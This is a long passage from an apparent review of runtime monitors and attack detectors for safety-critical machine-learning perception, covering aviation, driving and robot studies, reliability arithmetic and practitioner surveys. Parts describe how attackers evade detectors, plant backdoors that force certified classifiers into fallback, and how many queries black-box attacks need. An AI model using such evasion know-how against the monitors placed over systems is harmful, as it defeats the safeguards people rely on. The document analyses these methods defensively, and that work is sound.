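The most detailed recent test of several monitors together comes from aviation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in a camera image so that an aircraft can work out its position while landing.

The design of detectors for a complete system distinguishes the conditions engineers built the system for from those the network has learnt to handle. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this difference with road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the intended conditions of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is within them, but the network may have seen too few examples to recognise it.

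Dario and colleagues used three monitors, and the system rejected an image if any of them raised an alarm:

- The operating-conditions monitor ignores the image. It checks the aircraft's distance from the runway, its vertical and lateral path angles, and its roll, pitch and yaw against fixed limits. For example, the distance must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles.
- The image-statistics monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. It raises an alarm if any of the four is in the extreme tails of the training images, such as the outermost 1%.
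- The activation monitor uses numbers from the network's last layer before the output. The researchers grouped the values from correct training detections and recorded the minimum and maximum of each number in each group, which defines a "box". A new detection outside every box triggers an alarm. If one box allows 2 to 5 for one number and 0 to 1 for another, the pair (4, 0.5) fits and (4, 3) does not.

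The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had never seen. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the network missed a runway, reported one that wasn't there, or predicted a rectangle around a runway whose overlap with the true rectangle was less than 70% of their combined area. Under this strict standard, the network failed on 20.2% of images.

The last column of this table is a comparison that the paper does not make. It gives the safety gain expected from rejecting the same number of images at random:

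| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Activations | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard fell by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement one another, since the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. But the system rejected 40.8% of all images, and about three quarters of the rejected answers were correct. The error rate fell only from 20.2% on all images to 17.7% on those the system still answered.

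Only the activation monitor did much better than random rejection on this test set, with almost twice the gain expected by chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the operating-conditions monitor, which is designed to enforce limits rather than predict errors. The test set also includes images from outside those limits, and an aircraft on a normal approach might produce fewer of them.

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, at three strengths each. At the lightest level of noise, the image-statistics monitor rejected nearly every image, even though the network still read 68% of the images correctly. But at the middle level of frosted blur, it caught only about 16% of the network's errors. The activation monitor was much weaker on most corruptions and caught only about 6% under the heaviest noise.

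Dario and colleagues conclude that the system's availability with these monitors is too low for safety-critical use. They did not test any attacks. Their scheme would rely mainly on the activation monitor to detect attacks, and Yao and colleagues' medical results suggest that an adaptive attacker could learn to keep the activations within normal limits.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check for aircraft. The check would discard a position estimate if the network's internal values lacked the features that its estimates normally depend on, even if the image looked valid and confidence appeared high.

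### Comparing independent sensors

A system that perceives its surroundings in several ways can compare the results. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) describe a car that runs separate networks on camera and lidar data. One monitor compares the objects the networks detect within a safety zone, which expands with the car's speed. Another looks for scenes unlike the training data and is meant to switch the car to a simpler perception system that uses fixed geometric rules. A remote operator can step in if the car can't resolve a problem itself.

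The team tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one scene, a box with a poster of a car on it stood in the road. The camera network labelled it a truck, but the lidar network found no vehicle, and this disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In the other scene, a person lay in the road, a posture missing from the training data, and the second monitor triggered a stop.

After the researchers retrained the network on recordings of the person, the alarm no longer went off. From then on, the person's safety depended on the ordinary driving software.

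These tests show that the monitors can work on a moving car, but Aslam and colleagues report no detection or false alarm rates. They also did not test the switch to the rule-based system, the most interesting part of the design. Majority voting requires at least three outputs. With only two networks, a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which network to trust.

Comparing sensors could help against some attacks, since a projected image of a pedestrian should not show up as a solid object in lidar data. But if the car brakes whenever its sensors disagree, the attacker can still cause the sudden stop that the Ben-Gurion researchers caused with phantom images, so the comparison helps only if the system can work out which sensor is right.

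### Safety margins that widen with uncertainty

A robot can also keep moving but leave more room for error. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, developed a controller for robots whose networks estimate the distance and direction of an obstacle. Simplified to a single measurement, its safety margin is

margin = r × current uncertainty,

where r is the largest ratio of error to uncertainty in a set of familiar examples, after the removal of outliers. If r is 0.5 metres per unit of uncertainty, a score of 0.2 gives a margin of 10 centimetres, and a score of 2 gives a metre. The controller then changes the robot's planned movement as little as it can while respecting the margin.

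Yun and Azizan tested this in simulation on a small racing car trained with round obstacles. They then gave it much larger squares, triangles and stars, and ran 1,000 trials with each controller. SCOD and deep ensembles are two ways of measuring uncertainty. SCOD compares a new input with a summary of the training data, while a deep ensemble measures how much several networks disagree:

| Controller | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
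|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin using SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin using a deep ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

An engineer choosing by AUROC alone would have picked the wrong detector. The ensemble detected unfamiliar obstacles better than SCOD, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956. But its uncertainty scores rose so high that the margins blocked the car's path, which made the car much less useful.

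The SCOD version's margin did not reliably bound the error, even though its results look excellent. The true distance was within the estimated range only about 21% of the time. The results also depended on removing outliers from the familiar examples. When Yun and Azizan kept the outliers, the car got stuck in 71.7% of trials.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) takes a related approach to adaptive cruise control. The system estimates the range of situations that could have produced the network's output and acts on the riskiest one. For example, if the car ahead could be between 20 and 35 metres away, the controller would brake as if it were 20 metres away.

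In simulations with different weather and roads, this prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 scenarios that had been unsafe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. The method can fail when the true situation is outside the estimated range. An attacker would presumably try to cause this failure by making the network wrong without making it look uncertain, but neither of these studies included attacks.

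### What happens after a rejection

Most of the monitors above have to hand over to something else. Hodge and colleagues say developers need to specify in advance what a system does immediately after an alarm, how it assesses the alarm's impact and how someone will fix the cause.

For a landing aircraft, the obvious fallback is to go around, which means climbing away and approaching again. The distances that Dario and colleagues allow range from 3 nautical miles to 0.08. At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed for an airliner, that leaves between about 77 seconds and about 2 seconds. An early alarm gives the pilot time to look out of the window, but a late one interrupts a landing that may have been going well. If the runway's appearance caused the alarm, the next approach may trigger it again, when the aircraft has less fuel.

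A car can stop, but a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. Pulling over can also be dangerous, as when the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian. Handing control to the driver takes time. If the driver needed five seconds to look up and understand the scene, a car at 100 km/h would travel about 140 metres before the driver took over. Drivers who seldom have to intervene may also stop paying attention, and Uber's operator in Tempe was looking at her phone.

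A clinic usually has more time because a doctor can read a rejected scan later. This causes delay and extra work, as in the Thai clinics, and for a suspected stroke even a short delay could do harm. Doctors also make mistakes, so the relevant comparison is between the network's and the doctor's error rates on the rejected scans.

### Tests that combine attacks and detectors

The most informative test would be closed-loop, meaning that the network's outputs move the vehicle and so change what its camera sees next. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes how researchers replay the same simulated scenarios with and without a monitor, then count the dangerous events the monitor prevented and the unnecessary interventions it made. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies Guerin and colleagues' three measures to a driving monitor.

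None of the driving and robot tests above combined a detector with a deliberate attack on the network. Burbano and colleagues' drone simulation and Ma and colleagues' driving tests measured the effects of attacks on whole systems, but did not test whether a detector would have prevented the harm. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that a malicious-input detector reduces how often a car crashes.

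A proper test would also need runs without attacks, to measure how much the detector reduces availability, and an adaptive attacker. That attacker should be free to try instead to make the detector reject as many inputs as possible.

### Attacks that force rejections

Forcing a detector to reject an input should usually be easier than getting past it, because rejection only requires a high suspicion score. In the runway study, light noise made one monitor reject nearly every image, though an attacker would need a way to get that noise into the camera feed.

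Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, examined a version of this attack on certified classifiers that use a fallback when they can't prove that an answer is stable. An attacker can't make a valid proof wrong but can prevent the classifier from finding one, which triggers the fallback.

The researchers did this by planting a backdoor. An attacker who controls training adds an objective that makes proofs fail whenever a trigger is present. An attacker who can only add training data assigns random labels to images containing the trigger, so the network never learns a stable answer for them.

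On handwritten digits, the trigger was a white square four pixels wide. With ε = 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker who controlled training cut the share of images with a valid proof from about 97% to 14.6%. An attacker who poisoned 1% of the data cut it from about 97% to 33.8% in a network trained to make proofs easier. But at ε = 0.05, poisoning the same kind of network had almost no effect. The defences the researchers tried made little difference.

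Lorenz and colleagues describe the effect on the whole system with two formulas. If a is the share of inputs that go to the fallback, then

total usefulness = (1 − a) × usefulness of the network + a × usefulness of the fallback

total cost = cost of the network + a × cost of the fallback

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 scans a day and a doctor needs five minutes to review each one the system rejects. If the system rejects 2.9% of scans, the doctor needs about two and a half hours a day to review them. If an attacker tampers with the scanner and raises the rejection rate to 85.4%, each day's rejected scans take about 71 hours to review. Patients could then wait days for a diagnosis even if the network never gave a wrong answer.

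In one driving example, a sticker on a traffic sign makes every affected car prompt its driver to take over, which would not work in a driverless taxi.

Wider safety margins have the same weakness, since an attacker who can raise the uncertainty score can stop a robot without touching it. Even with no attacker, Yun and Azizan's ensemble version got stuck in two thirds of its trials. An attacker gains less from forcing rejections if the system has a fallback that still gives a usable answer, such as an independent distance sensor, provided the same attack doesn't also affect the fallback.

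## From a detection rate to a reliability figure

A detector that catches 95% of attacks may still make a system more harmful. Whether it does depends on how often attacks happen, how often the network makes ordinary mistakes, and how much damage each kind of failure does.

### Expected harm per input

Expected harm is the average harm per input over a long period of use. For a system with a detector, it is roughly

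H = a(1 − d)s·A + (1 − a)e·E + (1 − a)f·F

where

- a is the share of inputs that are malicious
- d is the detection rate
- s is the share of missed attacks that make the network give a wrong answer
- e is the share of legitimate inputs that the detector accepts and the network gets wrong
- f is the false alarm rate
- A, E and F are the average harm from a successful attack, an ordinary error and a false alarm, all in the same unit.

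The three terms are the harm from missed attacks, from ordinary errors and from false alarms. A claimed detection rate supplies only d.

Two invented examples show how much the other quantities matter. In both, a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error (1 unit), and a false alarm does a hundredth as much. The detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and every attack it misses succeeds. It is no better than chance at rejecting the network's ordinary errors. In the first example, a car's camera receives one malicious input per million, and its network gets 0.1% of legitimate inputs wrong. In the second, 1% of an online service's inputs are malicious, and its network gets 0.01% of legitimate inputs wrong.

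| Harm per million inputs | Car, no detector | Car, with detector | Service, no detector | Service, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1 | 0.05 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Ordinary errors | 1,000 | 990 | 99 | 98 |
| False alarms | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99 |
| Total | 1,001 | 1,090 | 10,099 | 697 |

The same detector reduces the service's total harm by 93% but increases the car's by about 9%. For the car to benefit, attacks would have to be almost 100 times as common or almost 100 times as harmful. The equation leaves out the harm a fallback does after a correct rejection. Including it would add 95 units for the service and almost nothing for the car.

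Engineers can estimate e and f from ordinary operation, and studies of complete systems give some idea of F. The share of malicious inputs, a, is much harder to estimate because the field records contain few confirmed attacks and no count of inputs. It may be more useful to calculate how common attacks would need to be for the detector to reduce harm, and then ask whether that rate is plausible.

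### When most alarms are false

With one attack per million inputs, the car's detector rejects about 10,000 legitimate inputs per million and catches 0.95 attacks. That is about 10,500 false alarms for each attack caught. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is genuine:

P(attack | alarm) = a·d / (a·d + (1 − a)f)

For the car, this is about 0.01%. Even for the online service, where one input in 100 is malicious, about half of the alarms are false.

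When an event is rare, most alarms from even an accurate detector can be false. People often overlook this, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the idea to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If the software detected every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be genuine. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would reduce this only to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would reduce it to about 2%, even if the software still detected every intrusion.

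Citing research on operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, Axelsson suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. He acknowledged that nobody had tested this for intrusion detection. Even when a car responds to its detector automatically, its passengers and manufacturer can lose faith in the detector. Uber had weakened its test car's emergency braking because of worries about false alarms.

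Besides raising the detector's threshold, engineers can reduce false alarms by having it make fewer decisions. Axelsson grouped his million records into 100,000 events of ten records each, which cuts false alarms tenfold if the false alarm rate per decision stays the same. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* instead analyses waiting-time policies for deciding how to respond to alarms.

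A camera system could respond only after three suspicious frames in a row. Suppose one three-frame sequence in a million contains an attack. If the frames were independent, the false alarm rate would fall from 1% to 0.01³, or one in a million, while the detection rate would fall only from 95% to 0.95³, or about 86%. The system would then raise slightly more than one false alarm for each attack it caught.

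As with the attacks on sign readers, however, successive frames are unlikely to be independent. If each false alarm had a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, the false alarm rate for three frames would be 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25%, which still means more than 2,500 false alarms for each attack caught. Waiting for the two extra frames also takes 0.2 seconds at ten frames a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 5.6 metres. An attacker who knew the rule could also keep the attack brief, like the phantom images the Ben-Gurion researchers projected.

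### Why error rates cannot simply be multiplied

If a network is wrong on 1% of inputs and a detector misses 5% of bad inputs, it is tempting to conclude that both fail on 0.05%. The correct calculation is

P(both fail) = P(network is wrong) × P(detector misses it, given that the network is wrong).

The second probability may be very different from the detector's average miss rate. Take a network and a monitor for ordinary errors, with these invented figures:

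| Images | Share of all images | Network is wrong | Monitor would miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Foggy | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Averaged over all images, the network is wrong 1.09% of the time and the monitor would miss 6.8% of errors. Both fail on 0.50% of images, nearly seven times the 0.07% that multiplying these averages gives, because fog makes both worse.

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to gain reliability by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a theory of how such versions fail together. At its centre is what Eckhardt and Lee call the intensity of coincident errors, which describes how prone programmers are to make mistakes that cause several versions to fail at once. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly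 written version fails on input x. For two versions written independently,

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

A variance can't be negative, and this one is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the two versions fail together more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would predict, even if the teams never speak to each other.

The prospects are better if the teams have to use different methods, a case that Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modelling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, analysed. An input that is hard for method A may then be easy for method B, and the formula becomes

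P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if both methods do poorly on the same inputs and negative if each does well where the other does poorly. When it is negative, the pair does better than multiplication predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that diverse versions can be expected to be somewhat more reliable than a single version.

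These models were designed for programs that people write, but the arithmetic applies to any two components. A detector that reads the network's own activations, or was trained on the same images, may well fail on the same inputs. Checking a camera network with lidar is more promising. Either way, developers have to measure how often the network and its detector fail together. The activation monitor in the runway study did much better than chance, so a monitor can be useful even when it shares the network's source of information. Adaptive attackers are a harder case because they look for inputs that defeat both.

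### How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Supporting a failure rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

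*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse on injuries.

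Waymo's cars have now driven nearly 275 million miles, so a large operator can now cover the distance. But the calculation assumes that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same throughout, and Waymo has changed its software several times in response to recalls.

Aviation has much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft, although the official figure excluded software faults. Supporting such a rate by testing would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

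Littlewood and Strigini don't consider the target absurd, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But they argue that nobody can show in advance that complex software meets the target. If an assessor starts with no relevant knowledge and watches a program run for t hours without failing, there is only a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing.

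Finding and fixing faults doesn't close the gap either, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures it was 70 times, so each improvement in reliability took proportionally longer. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a neural network carries the same risk, perhaps a greater one, because it can change the network's answers to many inputs at once.

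With a monitor, the network itself can be less reliable, but the monitor's miss rate is hard to show. If a network fails less than once in 100,000 hours and a monitor misses fewer than one in 10,000 of those failures, together they achieve a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Showing the network's failure rate would take 300,000 hours. Showing the monitor's miss rate would take about 30,000 real network failures, all of them caught, and at one failure per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take 3 billion hours. Engineers can create failures in a simulator, but they then have to show that these resemble real ones.

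Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the wider system so that it doesn't depend on extreme software reliability. Their example is the British nuclear industry, whose guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 successful tests would support that figure. The industry relies on separate, redundant safety mechanisms for any further reliability it needs.

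### Attackers respond to the defence

All these calculations rely on future inputs resembling past ones. This is reasonable for fog, which isn't affected by the monitor. But attackers respond to a detector, so both the share of malicious inputs (a) and the detection rate (d) may change once it is in use.

If each new attack has a 5% chance of getting past a detector, an attacker who can keep trying will need 20 attempts on average to succeed, and by the 3/p rule has about a 95% chance of succeeding within 60. The average detection rate over those 60 attempts may still be 95%, but if the attacker reuses the successful input across a fleet, the detection rate for that input will be close to zero.

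A detector may also reduce harm by deterring some attackers, and the attacks it prevents this way never appear in its detection statistics. But Axelsson expected wider use of intrusion detection to lead to more attacks on the detectors themselves. He also noted the old security lore that intruders do best to strike during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

A long period without successful attacks could therefore mean that the detector works, that nobody has tried to attack, or that attackers are still looking for a weakness. A longer period without successful attacks does little to distinguish these explanations. Adaptive tests are more informative because the testers know that someone competent is trying to defeat the detector.

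### Combining tests with other evidence

In a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for cases where distance driven without an accident is the only evidence of safety. Developers usually have other evidence, such as simulations, design reviews and proofs about simple components. An assurance case sets out the argument that connects this evidence to a safety claim. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes one approach, Assurance 2.0, which requires the argument to deal explicitly with "defeaters", or reasons it might be wrong.

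Bayesian statistics is one way to quantify such evidence. An assessor assigns probabilities to possible failure rates before testing, then updates them with the results. But few assessors can justify a probability for every possible rate, and when failures are rare, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the initial ones.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. For Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor need only state a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lowest rate that is physically possible. The method then finds the starting assumptions that fit those statements but give the least favourable result. After n miles without a death, the lowest justified confidence that the death rate is below p is

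θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% gives

n ≈ ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Let p be the human death rate and ε a hundredth of it. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure is 275 million.

The lower figure therefore depends on being 90% sure, before any testing on public roads, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which is a lot to ask. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of this confidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car without using machine learning, because engineers can verify these by established methods. A malicious-input detector that is a neural network would be harder to verify, so it would probably add less confidence.

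After 43 deaths, the method would also require 78.9 billion miles to support a rate 20% below the human one, about 16 times the classical figure. If the assessor states only θ and ε, no amount of testing can support a claim better than ε.

The assumption that trials are independent is another weak point, especially for camera frames. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to cases where one failure may make the next more likely.

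Salako and Muhammad applied it to a monitor that allows or blocks a vehicle's planned movements. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. In their example, the assessor is 95% confident in the monitor when it makes its first mistake. If the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further correct decisions restores that confidence. But if the log shows a false alarm, and the assessor had not ruled out that a good monitor never raises one, the lowest confidence the assessor can justify falls to zero and never recovers, because in the worst case a good monitor would not have made this mistake.

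The less detailed log leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though both calculations are meant to be conservative. The assessor can avoid the permanent loss of confidence by giving evidence that even good monitors sometimes make each kind of mistake. Developers should record false alarms and missed dangers separately. The harm equation also requires this, since the two rarely do equal damage. Telling them apart is difficult because when a car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Salako and Muhammad assume these reconstructions are credible.

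They also describe a practical alternative to proving everything before launch, called "confidence bootstrapping", which Bishop and colleagues formalised. A company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation justifies more confidence. This limits the harm if the initial confidence was misplaced. Safe operation is weaker evidence that the system can withstand attacks, because a small deployment may not be worth attacking.

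Zhao and colleagues also calculated what happens when the software or its surroundings change. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 99% sure that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million more miles, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. If the assessor is only 10% sure, the lowest justified confidence in the new version is zero, however far either version has driven.

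The publication of a new attack is arguably a change of this kind, because the same car may now face inputs it has never met. To keep relying on the car's earlier record, the manufacturer would need good reason to think the attack doesn't work on its cars, and would probably have to try the attack to find out.

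## What practitioners report and what regulators require

To find out whether a newly published attack works on its product, a manufacturer needs staff who can try it. Surveys of people who build and protect machine learning systems suggest that many organisations lack the tools and knowledge to do this, and that few practitioners have knowingly encountered an attack. European law will nevertheless require high-risk systems to withstand attacks, though it doesn't require every system to have a detector.

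### Interviews at 28 organisations

For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all from Microsoft, interviewed 28 organisations about how they protected machine learning systems from attackers. They spoke to a developer and a security specialist at each organisation, although sometimes one person did both jobs. Ten organisations worked in cybersecurity, five in healthcare and four in government. None of the 28 was a startup or had physical products such as cars or drones.

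Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Only five of all 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was much more worried about deceptive emails and malware than about attacks on machine learning, which the analyst said looked "futuristic".

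The researchers also asked which single attack would affect each organisation most:

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the training data | 10 |
| Copying the model | 6 |
| Reconstructing private training data from the model | 4 |
| Planting a backdoor | 4 |
| Finding out whether a particular record was in the training data | 3 |
| Adversarial examples in digital inputs | 2 |
| Adversarial examples in the physical world | 0 |

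These choices total 29, but each of the 28 organisations could pick only one, so the table must contain a small mistake. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning was the most common choice partly because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse.

Only two organisations chose adversarial examples, which most detectors in laboratory studies are designed to catch. The sample included no carmakers, so this is weak evidence of what they fear. The interviews are also six years old, and some things have improved since. For example, the researchers called for a searchable catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and MITRE ATLAS now provides one.

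Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits were already secure against attacks. One respondent, who bought machine learning as an online service, expected the provider to handle attacks. A hospital could easily assume the same of the supplier of its scan-reading system.

One engineer had more realistic expectations, and didn't expect any system to be immune but wanted to know how it might fail and what the worst outcome would be. A detection rate provides neither piece of information.

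### How many practitioners have met an attack

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and by messaging members of online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. The survey was anonymous and unpaid. About 13% of respondents worked in healthcare and 11% in IT security.

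Twenty-four people (17.3%) said yes. But when the researchers read their descriptions, only five (3.6% of the sample) were about threats to machine learning itself:

- One person said that users spammed a recruitment system to improve their job search strategy.
- Two described image recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths.
- One reported, without details, that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs.
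- One said that a partner company's employees, whose job was to label training data, felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

Of the other 19 descriptions, nine were too vague to classify, six were about data breaches, and four were about ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power.

Only the two vehicle cases clearly involve a risk of injury, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused those errors on purpose. Their doubt suggests that even people who work with a system may not be able to tell an attack from an ordinary error. Without those cases, three of the 139 practitioners (2.2%) reported an attack, which fits the field records, where confirmed attacks on safety-critical networks are hard to find. The labelling case shows that some attackers are insiders, whom a detector that checks inputs during use wouldn't detect.

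The 3.6% and 2.2% figures are shares of people, so using either as the share of malicious inputs in a calculation of expected harm would be wrong. Someone who has met one attack may have worked on systems that processed millions of legitimate inputs.

### What worries practitioners more

Before mentioning any particular attack, Grosse and colleagues asked the respondents to name their most pressing security challenges. The researchers then sorted the replies into themes, and one reply could count towards several:

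| Theme | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Data, including leaks, sensitive records and sharing | 52 |
| Ordinary computer security | 35 |
| Attacks on machine learning | 21 |
| Organisational problems, such as explaining risks | 20 |
| Privacy and data protection law | 16 |
| Ordinary machine learning problems, such as changing data | 10 |

Attacks on machine learning came third, but only three replies specifically mentioned evasion, which covers adversarial examples, while seven mentioned poisoning. One respondent's main challenge was "achieving security guarantees while reducing false-positives". Setting a detector's threshold involves the same trade-off.

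The ranking shows that many practitioners who were thinking about security had more familiar problems in mind, such as leaked data and poor access control. Because the question was about security, the ranking can't be used to judge whether attacks hold back adoption more than ordinary unreliability does.

Later in the survey, Grosse and colleagues described evasion and asked respondents whether it was relevant to their work. Those who thought so most often mentioned its effect on a model's performance. Six considered it relevant but didn't see it as a security issue, and one of them suggested that it might just be overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely.

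Among those who dismissed evasion, 11 said attackers couldn't reach the system's inputs, 10 said evasion didn't apply to their use of AI, and 7 doubted anyone would have a reason to try it.

Organisations that had experienced a circumvention, or expected one, tended to have more protective measures, such as fail-safe plans and incident response procedures. They may have taken precautions only after something had gone wrong, or better procedures may have made them more likely to notice an attack.

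### What volunteers can show

A survey of volunteers can show that attacks happen, but it is poor evidence of how often. Nine people looked at the questionnaire and declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject, hadn't come across it or thought it irrelevant to their field. If many others stayed away for the same reasons, the survey probably overstates how common attacks are. Another person declined for confidentiality reasons, and refusals like that could leave attacks uncounted.

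The sample probably also overstates concern. Respondents who knew more about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them, and the researchers had recruited partly among people interested in the subject.

People may also express concern about anything a questionnaire mentions. Grosse and colleagues tested this by including a made-up threat, a pattern in the training data that would delete the model after training. Some respondents reported high concern about it, but respondents as a whole rated it significantly less relevant than any of the real attacks.

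### How outsiders can reach real systems

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what an outsider could see or change in their systems, and compared the answers with what researchers assume. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online communities, again without paying them. About 15.5% of respondents worked in healthcare and 9.2% for carmakers or their suppliers.

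Only 4.1% of respondents reported giving outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported the conditions for a black-box attack. A quarter gave outsiders no access to the training data, inputs, model or outputs.

The survey also asked how many queries an outsider could submit. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the smallest number of queries that each of 11 black-box attack papers needed:

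| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Attack papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | 0 |

The remaining 19.1% of respondents didn't answer. Access in practice tends to be all or nothing, so the fewest systems fall in the middle of the table, which is the range most of the papers studied. However, an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that permits a million. About 24% of respondents (the last three rows combined) allowed at least 1,000 queries, so the mismatch is less reassuring than it first looks. The successful attack on AdvQDet took up to 15,400 queries for one image, and at least 16.7% of respondents would have allowed that many.

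These figures support the complaint that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker, at least for online services. They are less relevant to vehicles, which attackers can buy and experiment on. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the kinds of access practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be greater.

Of the respondents, 48.1% took a model from a third party and trained it further, so an attacker could plant a backdoor in the original model without touching the respondents' own data. And 35.8% needed results in real time, which would rule out many detectors that run the network dozens of times per image.

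The researchers also asked practitioners to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers clustered around 50 and contained too little information to analyse. The researchers regard this as a weakness of the questionnaire, but it may also mean that most practitioners don't know.

Grosse and colleagues put the survey's margin of error at about 6%. That figure matches the standard formula,

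margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.25 / 271) ≈ 6%

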